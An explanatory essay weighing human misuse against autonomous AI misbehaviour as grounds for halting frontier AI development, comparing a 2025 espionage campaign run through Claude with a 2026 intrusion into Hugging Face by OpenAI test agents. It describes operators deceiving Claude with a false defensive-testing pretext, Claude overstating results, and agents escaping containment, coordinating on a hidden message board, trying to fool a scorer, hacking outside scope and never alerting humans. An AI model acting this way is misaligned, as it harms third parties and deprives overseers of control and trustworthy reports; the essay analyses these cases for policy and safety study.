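# Misuse by people and misbehaviour by AI models as grounds for halting AI development

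## What counts as misuse, as autonomous misbehaviour and as a halt

A person may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm, or a model may cause harm that nobody asked for while carrying out another task. Both have happened with the most capable models, known as frontier models. In 2025 a state-directed group used Anthropic's model Claude to run an intrusion campaign, and in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One possible response to such incidents is to stop developing more capable models, for a time or indefinitely. Does it matter for that decision whether a person or the model chose the harm?

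People with some power over AI development now openly discuss halting it. In September 2026 several heads of leading AI companies agreed on the need for a coordinated slowdown, while others in the industry objected to the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety alone, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. On a panel two months later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*.

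### Who intends the harm

Misuse is harm that a person intends and directs a model to cause. Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action by a model that neither its developer nor its user asked for or wanted. Both terms are close to those in a plan by Google DeepMind researchers for handling AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the routes to harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

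In this scheme, misuse means that a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the system "knowingly" causes harm the developer did not intend. A model might give confident answers that convince human checkers, despite having information that the answers are wrong. A mistake is harm that a system causes through a short run of outputs, but not "knowingly". Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. They build up slowly, so a single incident will rarely reveal them, and the argument about halting after an incident mostly does not apply to them.

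Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, without requiring anything like a guilty mind. Behaviour counts as misaligned if the reason for the harmful output lay in the system or its training, even if the model could not put that reason into words. If the reason lay in the outside world and the system could not have known it, the harm was a mistake. They give the example of a joke about death that would normally be funny but reaches a user at a funeral, when nobody had told the model where the user was.

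When deciding whether to halt, it is better to keep honest mistakes separate from autonomous misbehaviour, even though they fit the definition above because nobody wanted them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the two together, using "malfunction" for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended. An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. So does a system that takes a sarcastic remark for advice and recommends glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Better information and more capable models would prevent many such errors, and a halt would delay some of those improvements. Shah and colleagues also think it fairly implausible that a mistake alone could do severe harm, though they make exceptions for novel scientific research and for military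 uses. The autonomous misbehaviour that matters for a halt is therefore misalignment that has led to harmful action.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, arranges unintended behaviour along a scale. The mild end consists of plain errors, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. In the middle, a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another, because doing so advances its task. The far end would be a lasting goal incompatible with human control, which studies have not demonstrated in any deployed frontier model. The cases people now argue over fall in the middle, and behaviour need not be malicious to count. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on a widely read blog, describes the July 2026 intrusion as the work of a model too intent on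 succeeding at its task.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind grouped risks by what would reduce them, with one set of defences for bad human actors and another for badly behaved models. The two kinds of harm therefore have different everyday remedies by definition, but whether they also differ as reasons to halt development needs a separate argument. The categories also overlap, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

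Progress against one kind of harm is also not necessarily progress against the other. A model that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making models follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

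### Agents, reward hacking, safeguards and open weights

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little or no human input between steps. An ordinary chatbot asked about a holiday will suggest flights, while an agent will search the airlines' sites, fill in the forms and pay. An agent has more chances to do something its user would have forbidden when it takes more steps alone.

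Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to collect the reward without doing the job. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known case in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the course.

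Safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, and two kinds matter here. Access controls limit who may use a model and for what, through identity checks, restricted release, account bans and filters on requests. Containment limits what a model can reach during training, testing or deployment, regardless of who is using it, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection.

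An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Once they are published, the developer can no longer cut off a user who misuses the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

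### What each response stops

"Shut it down" can mean several things after an incident, and most of them are not halts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident plan for frontier AI, lists measures developers can take with a model that is already in service. The milder ones include blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and banning high-stakes uses. The most severe are taking the model off the market, cutting the power to it and destroying it. Even the paper's "moratorium" only keeps a withdrawn model from returning until independent reviewers approve it. Pausing a training run and halting a class of development go further, because they act on models that do not exist yet.

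| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Banning a user | That user's access through the developer | The model for everyone else, and rival models for the banned user |
| Restricting access | Use by people outside an approved group, or for certain purposes | The model for approved users and for the developer's own staff |
| Strengthening containment | The model's reach into systems it should not touch | The model itself, with whatever tendencies it has |
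| Withdrawing a model | Use of that model through its developer | Other models, any downloaded copies, and work on a successor |
| Pausing one training run | Progress on one future model | Existing models, the developer's other projects and all its competitors |
| Halting a whole class of development | Training of any new model of that class | Every model that already exists, and many ways of improving it |

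Bans and access restrictions act on people, so they are the obvious response to misuse. They do nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest user, or inside its developer's laboratory, where there is no outside user to ban. Containment is the obvious response in those cases, but CSIS states that it only reduces the chance that a misaligned agent can reach anything it could badly damage, and does not correct the misalignment.

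A company can withdraw a model without halting development. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Both companies went on building language models. O'Brien and colleagues cite the two cases as evidence that shutting down a faulty model is not unusual, but they expect withdrawal to get harder as other businesses come to depend on a model, since neither Tay nor Galactica had been around long enough for anyone to need it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. As described there,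 these powers apply to models that a developer already has and would not by themselves stop anyone from training new ones.

Milder measures also dominate the record of what organisations do after something goes wrong. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, found some action in response in 6,893 of them, and used a language model to sort those actions under 32 labels. One label covers limits on a system or its features, and another covers limits on where and how people use it, including suspending a project or delaying a launch. No label is specifically for stopping the training of more capable models. This shows that a halt is far outside normal practice, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, because the collection is full of everyday failures, such as invented legal citations and unsuitable children's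 videos, for which a halt would be absurd.

A pause in one training run is the smallest step that counts as a halt. Developers can combine it with other measures, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported on 26 August that it had locked away the weights of the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, tightened the isolation of its test environments, and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued, and some research was slowly restarting. These measures did not bind other companies.

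Halting a whole class of development would bind the others too, but it requires defining the class. One common proposal is to cap the computing power used to train a model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three powers a government might want: to restrict training, to restrict inference (running a finished model) and to restrict post-training (further training that adapts and improves a model after the main run). A halt on training would not remove existing models. According to the study, once a dangerous model has been trained, governments would have to concentrate on inference, and limits on training would matter less.

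O'Brien and colleagues point out that people also find ways to get more out of a finished model, by connecting it to new tools, building it into an agent or writing better instructions. These gains can come quickly, whereas a new base model takes months. A halt that covered only large training runs would not stop them. If the model's weights are public, withdrawing it is no real alternative, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

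So a halt is a poor way to deal with the incident that prompts it. It leaves the attacker with the tool and the misbehaving model unrestrained. Bans, containment and withdrawal can address those problems, if anything can. The case for a halt has to rest on what the incident reveals about future models, or about how ready people are to handle them. This is true of both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, though the argument may differ between the two.

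Developers have little settled guidance on how to respond to a given incident. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing incident-response models are not tailored to frontier AI. It calls for tested playbooks on when to freeze a model's training, cut off outside access to it or revert to an earlier version.

There are three main views on whether the source of the harm should decide if development stops. The first is that only autonomous misbehaviour is grounds for a halt, while misuse calls for tighter control over who may use a model. The second is that both are grounds for a halt and should count equally. The third is that neither is grounds for a halt.

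## Two intrusions compared: one directed by people, one by no one

The espionage campaign of 2025 and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 are useful to compare because they have so much in common. In both, AI agents needed little human help to break into organisations' computers without permission and steal data and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account). The people running the agents in 2025 wanted this to happen, but nobody did in 2026.

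### The spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to spy on organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main account of the case, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, is slightly more cautious and calls the group a likely China-linked espionage actor.

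The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and use software tools. The group's operators began each operation by entering a target. Without input from Claude, they chose about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was doing defensive testing, in which a company pays people to look for weak points in its own systems. They also gave Claude the work as separate tasks, without the context that would have revealed its purpose. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

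Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen credentials, copied data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. It also kept detailed notes so that operators could resume after a break. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had what it wanted. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. The figure is therefore a rough measure of how much of the work Claude did, and does not show how much control it had.

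The operators kept control of the operation. They did 10 to 20% of the work, which was mostly making decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to breaking in and the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and they had the final say over which data to take. Anthropic describes two typical sequences. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operators spent little time on these sequences, but they could have called off the operation at any point during that time.

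Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So even this clear case of misuse included some behaviour that nobody had asked for, though it hindered the attackers and harmed no one else.

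A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but Anthropic did not name them or say how much the group stole, so the damage is hard for outsiders to judge. But the group wanted the information for intelligence purposes, and banning its accounts did not recover any of it.

Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the activity because it was so persistent. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its automatic filters for detecting signs of hacking and began building tools to spot autonomous attacks earlier. None of these measures affected the training of new models. Anthropic asked why it should keep developing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that defenders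 need the same abilities, and that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence.

Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. The company had good evidence about which work on its platform was done by people and which by Claude, but much less about the group's other activities or its plans for the stolen data.

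### Two months of warning signs at OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of a test. OpenAI measures what its models can do before deciding which safeguards they need, and one of its tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a target program and must break in through one particular flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret code called a flag.

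OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous hacking. Instead, it relied on containing the agents in environments cut off from each other and from the open internet. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, which they needed for legitimate work.

Agents had been using that store for other purposes since the spring. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding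 their own, turning the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

By 26 May agents had found a way through the store to the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation continue after seeing models escape their test environment in late May. On 13 May an agent had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file, and on 26 May agents used several more to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it was the same kind of conduct on a smaller scale.

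On 11 June OpenAI began training the model that would later do most of the damage, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The chronology describes the model as experimental and meant to be highly persistent. The model had access to the package store, including the messages that earlier models had left there.

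On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call correctly traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was the clearest chance anyone had to prevent the attack.

The agents' traffic grew until it knocked out the store on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had created unauthorised accounts and gained administrator-level control, and they took the store offline. They launched a rebuilt version on 6 July with the known weaknesses fixed, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. When the tests resumed, its incident response leaders still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

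OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had also emailed top executives, months before the attack, with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and they added no security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced the report and called for OpenAI to replace its management. The newspaper had seen the emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the unnamed employees. That claim is consistent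 with what another OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a system the company did not monitor by default.

### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Most of those that later took part in the attack ran on the persistent research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with safeguards that were missing here.

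Much of what the public knows about the following days comes from three outside investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

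Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July. One of them had concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way, and that night it left a message in the rebuilt store asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined this new board and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Much of the traffic was about cheating. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

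The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes it in a short summary of the findings. It came about in small steps:

- On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset from a similar test. It asked the other agents whether any of them had a way to log in.
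- On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were open to view on the internet, and posted them on the board.
- Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to hand over private data. Hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing and joined in.
- That afternoon agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

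About 700 agents took part in all. Among those active on the board, the share involved in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% during 11 July.

No single agent planned the campaign from the start. Some agents took on coordinating roles once it was under way and assigned others to different parts of it. The agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating, sending out hundreds of assignments, was not a main organiser of the attack. It sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems had any link to the test, and apparently did not pursue it further when they found none.

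The agents developed a system of permissions, using words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources and stop each other from taking risky steps. Sometimes this worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email, saying it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Another time, an agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. GTG-1002's human operators had also given or withheld permission at the important moments, but in July 2026 only other agents did.

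Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed only one specific route into one specific target, and one agent wrote during the attack, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. More typically, an agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and carried on. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

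OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier ones had left behind and used it to break further into OpenAI's own systems. This set off an alert, which led OpenAI to discover a day later that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

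The details call for caution. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential information from their report. The totals of 1,200 and 700 agents are best read as good estimates. The order of events is more certain because OpenAI's own log of the main steps largely matches it.

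OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or in other agents' records. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat, and the investigators did not identify harming Hugging Face as one of the agents' aims.

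### What the intrusions damaged

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models, datasets and applications it hosts for the public.

A fuller account followed on 27 July. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents still stole credentials, read an internal database, reached the company's source code and gained administrative control over several groups of servers. The only customer content they had accessed was answers to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

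The agents also showed some restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that whenever they sent Hugging Face's cloud services a command that could have destroyed something, they used a mode that only simulates the result. But by OpenAI's account they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, made changes in a private code repository and downloaded four such repositories. They also stored material using an account on a third company's platform, and broke into software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July. OpenAI reports that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

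Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to the police. Booth called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and added that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. On the public evidence, the 2025 campaign probably did more lasting harm, since a state-sponsored group obtained information from governments and large companies and had a use for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took source code, credentials and test material, but they were trying to cheat on a test and soon lost their access. Anyone who thinks the 2026 intrusion is the stronger reason to halt development needs an argument other than the damage it did.

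### The same actions, with different origins

The two intrusions are hard to tell apart by their actions alone. In both, many copies of a model worked in parallel, faster than any human team could. They looked for weak points, gathered credentials, used these to get further in, and copied out data. MITRE's entry on the 2025 campaign lists the methods that the group used Claude for, such as scanning networks, logging in with stolen credentials and collecting data from internal databases. Much of that list also describes what happened at Hugging Face.

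The two intrusions differ in where the decision to attack came from. GTG-1002 had chosen its victims before Claude did anything, and they would not have been attacked without the group. At OpenAI, people set the goal of passing a hacking test, and the agents turned this into an attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. No OpenAI employee chose the target, approved any step of the intrusion or knew it was happening.

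OpenAI's staff still played a part in the attack. They trained a model to be persistent, ran it without the usual safeguards and let the tests continue after several warnings. Marcus objects to the phrase "rogue agents" because he says the agents do what people program them to do. He has a point about responsibility, since a careless company can be to blame for an outcome it did not want. But the attack still counts as autonomous misbehaviour, because nobody at OpenAI asked for it or wanted it.

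The two intrusions also differed in who knew about the wrongdoing. In 2025 the operators knew that they had no permission, and they told Claude that they did. In 2026 the agents recorded in their own reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, while the people in charge of them did not know it was happening. This difference affects what human oversight could have achieved. GTG-1002's operators reviewed every important step and did not want to stop. OpenAI's staff would have wanted to stop the attack, but nothing in the test required an agent to ask them first. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after the event, and an alert helps only if the person who receives it acts. On 27 June the staff on call had received an alert and let the test continue.

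| | GTG-1002 campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The group's operators, who wanted intelligence | OpenAI staff set a hacking test, and the agents made cheating on it their aim |
| Who chose the target | The operators, who picked about 30 organisations | The agents, step by step and without human approval |
| Who knew it was unauthorised | The operators, who told Claude that it was defensive testing | Many of the agents, judging by their written reasoning, but nobody at OpenAI |
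| What damage followed | A handful of successful intrusions, with data going to a state-sponsored group | Stolen credentials, code and test answers, and a costly clean-up, with no tampering found in public models |
| Who could have stopped it | The operators at each approval, or Anthropic by detecting them sooner | OpenAI staff, who had signs of trouble from May and an alert on 27 June |
| What the developer did in the first days | Banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities | Stopped the test, cut off network access, informed Hugging Face and the public, then locked away the research model and stopped training it |

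## The view that only autonomous misbehaviour is grounds for a halt

Anthropic responded to the 2025 spying campaign with bans, and OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by pausing some of its training. If only autonomous misbehaviour is grounds for a halt, both companies chose roughly the right kind of response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by the blog thezvi. His reason fits this view, but the view goes further by also ruling out misuse as a reason to stop.

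### The argument from remedies

The case for the view turns on which remedy would reach the cause of the harm:

1. Halting frontier development is costly, because it delays the benefits of better models along with the dangers. It makes sense only if cheaper measures would leave the cause of the harm in place.
2. In a case of misuse, the model did what a person told it to do. That person's intention turned a useful ability into an attack, so removing the person's access removes the cause.
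3. In a case of autonomous misbehaviour, nobody asked for the harm, so there is no user to remove. The cause lies in the model and in the training that produced it.
4. The developer will probably train its next model in much the same way. The successor may then combine the same fault with greater abilities.
5. Withdrawing the present model does nothing about the successor. Until the developer can correct the fault, or show that a new model lacks it, the only sure way to avoid a more capable model with the same fault is not to train one.

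The two intrusions fit this argument well. A more obedient Claude would have been just as useful to GTG-1002. At OpenAI, the agents would probably have behaved the same way if someone else had launched the same test with the same instructions.

Still, removing a user does not fully remove the cause, because a banned group can move to another model. A halt would not stop the group either, since existing models would remain. The argument can therefore rest on the weaker claim that banning people who misuse today's models does some good, while a halt on training does almost nothing to stop them.

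The claim that an autonomous incident leaves nobody to remove also needs qualifying, because mistakes by OpenAI's staff contributed to the attack. If better containment and monitoring would have prevented it, then a less drastic remedy exists and the argument does not justify a halt. The best reply is that containment has to hold against the model itself. OpenAI's repaired package store kept the agents off the internet for only two days. A successor that is better at finding flaws will need stronger containment, but closing a user's account does not become harder just because the model is more capable.

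The argument also depends heavily on whether the fault recurs across models. The other unreleased model's break-in to OpenAI's own systems that July is only weak evidence that it does, because that model built on material the earlier agents had left.

A further advantage of a halt over autonomous misbehaviour is that the developer can resume once it has found and corrected the fault. A halt over misuse would never end if it had to last until nobody wanted to misuse a capable model, because some people always will. It could end if it only had to last until access controls improved, and some of the precedents below ended that way.

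### The argument as an update on evidence

Probability is a useful way to state how much an incident reveals about future models. Let H be the claim that developers cannot keep models of this class within their instructions. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that someone gives H a probability of 20% before any incident, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

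odds after = odds before × (chance of the incident if H is true ÷ chance of the incident if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds of H start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An autonomous incident that is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. A misuse incident that is only 1.1 times as likely if H is true raises them to 1.1 to 4, or about 22%. Someone who reasons this way should be much more worried by the autonomous incident, even if it did less damage.

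The ratio for misuse is above one because GTG-1002 got Claude to do something that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, which is a slight sign that such training does not hold. The sign is only slight because the operators lied about who they were, and a model that followed its developer's instructions perfectly might have believed them too. If a user persuaded a model to help with an attack that the model recognised as criminal, the ratio would be well above 1.1. Some cases of misuse are therefore real evidence for H, which the simple version of the argument does not account for.

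The ratio of four for autonomous misbehaviour could also be too high. Suppose it comes from an 80% chance of the incident if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. If the developer was careless, or made unusual choices in training, that second chance might be 50% instead. The ratio would then drop to 1.6, and the probability of H would rise only to about 29%. This matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, which other developers could avoid doing. However, poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why so many of them carried on after recognising that the attack was out of bounds.

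The attack involved about 700 agents, but they shared a few models and a message board. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 700, and their number should not raise the estimate much.

Whether to halt depends on the stakes as well as the probability of H. In a simple model, a halt does a fixed amount of harm, prevents a fixed loss if H is true, and prevents nothing if H is false. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability of H is greater than that harm divided by that loss.

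| Loss that a halt prevents if H is true | Probability of H needed to justify a halt | After the misuse incident (22%) | After the autonomous incident (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost of the halt | 67% | No halt | No halt |
| 3 times the cost | 33% | No halt | Halt |
| 10 times the cost | 10% | Halt | Halt |

Only the middle row supports the view. In the bottom row, the original 20% justified a halt before anything had gone wrong, so the incidents make no difference. People who expect H to end in catastrophe are probably in that position. They may well find the Hugging Face intrusion more alarming than the spying campaign, but they should not say that they were waiting for it before supporting a halt. The view that only autonomous misbehaviour can trigger a halt suits people in the middle row, who think the danger might justify a halt but are not yet convinced that it does.

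### Misuse as evidence that nobody can control access

One objection is that H is the wrong claim to test against a case of misuse. Misuse bears much more directly on another claim, A, that developers cannot keep models of this class away from people who would do great harm with them. If A also starts at 20%, and a misuse incident is four times as likely when A is true as when it is false, then an incident raises the probability of A to 50%, the same as H after the autonomous incident.

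Misuse might also justify a halt if nobody can control access to AI models. Every more capable model would sooner or later reach people who want to use it for harm, and the developer would have no effective way to cut off their access. The argument from remedies would then apply to misuse too, because access controls that don't work leave the cause in place.

Someone who wants to exclude misuse from the grounds for a halt has two decent replies. The first is that an incident of misuse is weak evidence for A, because a popular model has so many users that some will misuse it even if the developer's controls are good. If an incident is certain when A is true and 90% likely when A is false, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the incident barely raises the probability of A. The scale of the harm and how long the culprits went undetected are better evidence than the fact that misuse happened.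 By those measures, the 2025 campaign is mixed evidence, because some of the intrusions succeeded but Anthropic caught the group.

The other reply is that a developer who cannot control access can still train a model and not release it. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so withholding release is an option for preventing misuse that lies between tighter access and a halt. It is much less useful against autonomous misbehaviour, since keeping the research model inside OpenAI did not protect Hugging Face.

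I think this second reply is the best argument for treating the two kinds of harm differently, but it has a limit.

Withholding a model works only while its weights stay secret and other developers withhold theirs too. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their incident plan because the restrictions they discuss are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. A thief or dishonest employee could also get around a decision not to release a model.

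The view that only autonomous misbehaviour is grounds for a halt is too strong in principle, because misuse becomes a reason to stop making dangerous models if access controls fail and developers cannot keep the weights to themselves. The view may still be right for now, depending on how well access controls work.

### Biology: the anthrax letters and the 2014 funding pause

In other fields, governments have had to choose between restricting people and stopping work. In October 2001 someone sent four letters containing anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to *Bioterrorism*, a short history by the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States.

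Congress responded with rules about people and laboratories. An October 2001 law barred certain people from access to the listed pathogens, and a June 2002 law added security requirements. According to a slide history from the Federal Select Agent Program (2023), laboratories must register, inspectors visit them, and the FBI checks each person who wants access. A laboratory that had not registered under the older, looser rules could not work with the listed agents until it registered. Research continued for everyone who qualified. The number of registered organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 at the end of 2022, while the number of approved people rose from 7,636 to 8,516.

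The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003. That is encouraging, but the count would miss an approved scientist who quietly took a sample, and the FBI's prime suspect in the anthrax case was a US Army scientist. Removing the user is a good remedy only if the authorities can identify the user, which took years in that case.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities (U.S. government, 2014). Before the pause, two laboratories at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had come close to exposing their own workers to anthrax and avian flu, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had lost track of some vials of smallpox, as Smithsonian Magazine recounted. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful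 in mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. According to a U.S. government FAQ published that November, NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Officials could grant exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security.

This is the closest of the precedents to a halt on training, because it stopped people from making new and more dangerous things. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) points out that the accidents behind it were "unrelated" to the research that the government paused. No enhanced flu virus had escaped. But the accidents had taught officials that good laboratories make mistakes with dangerous material, so they paused the work in which a mistake would do the most harm.

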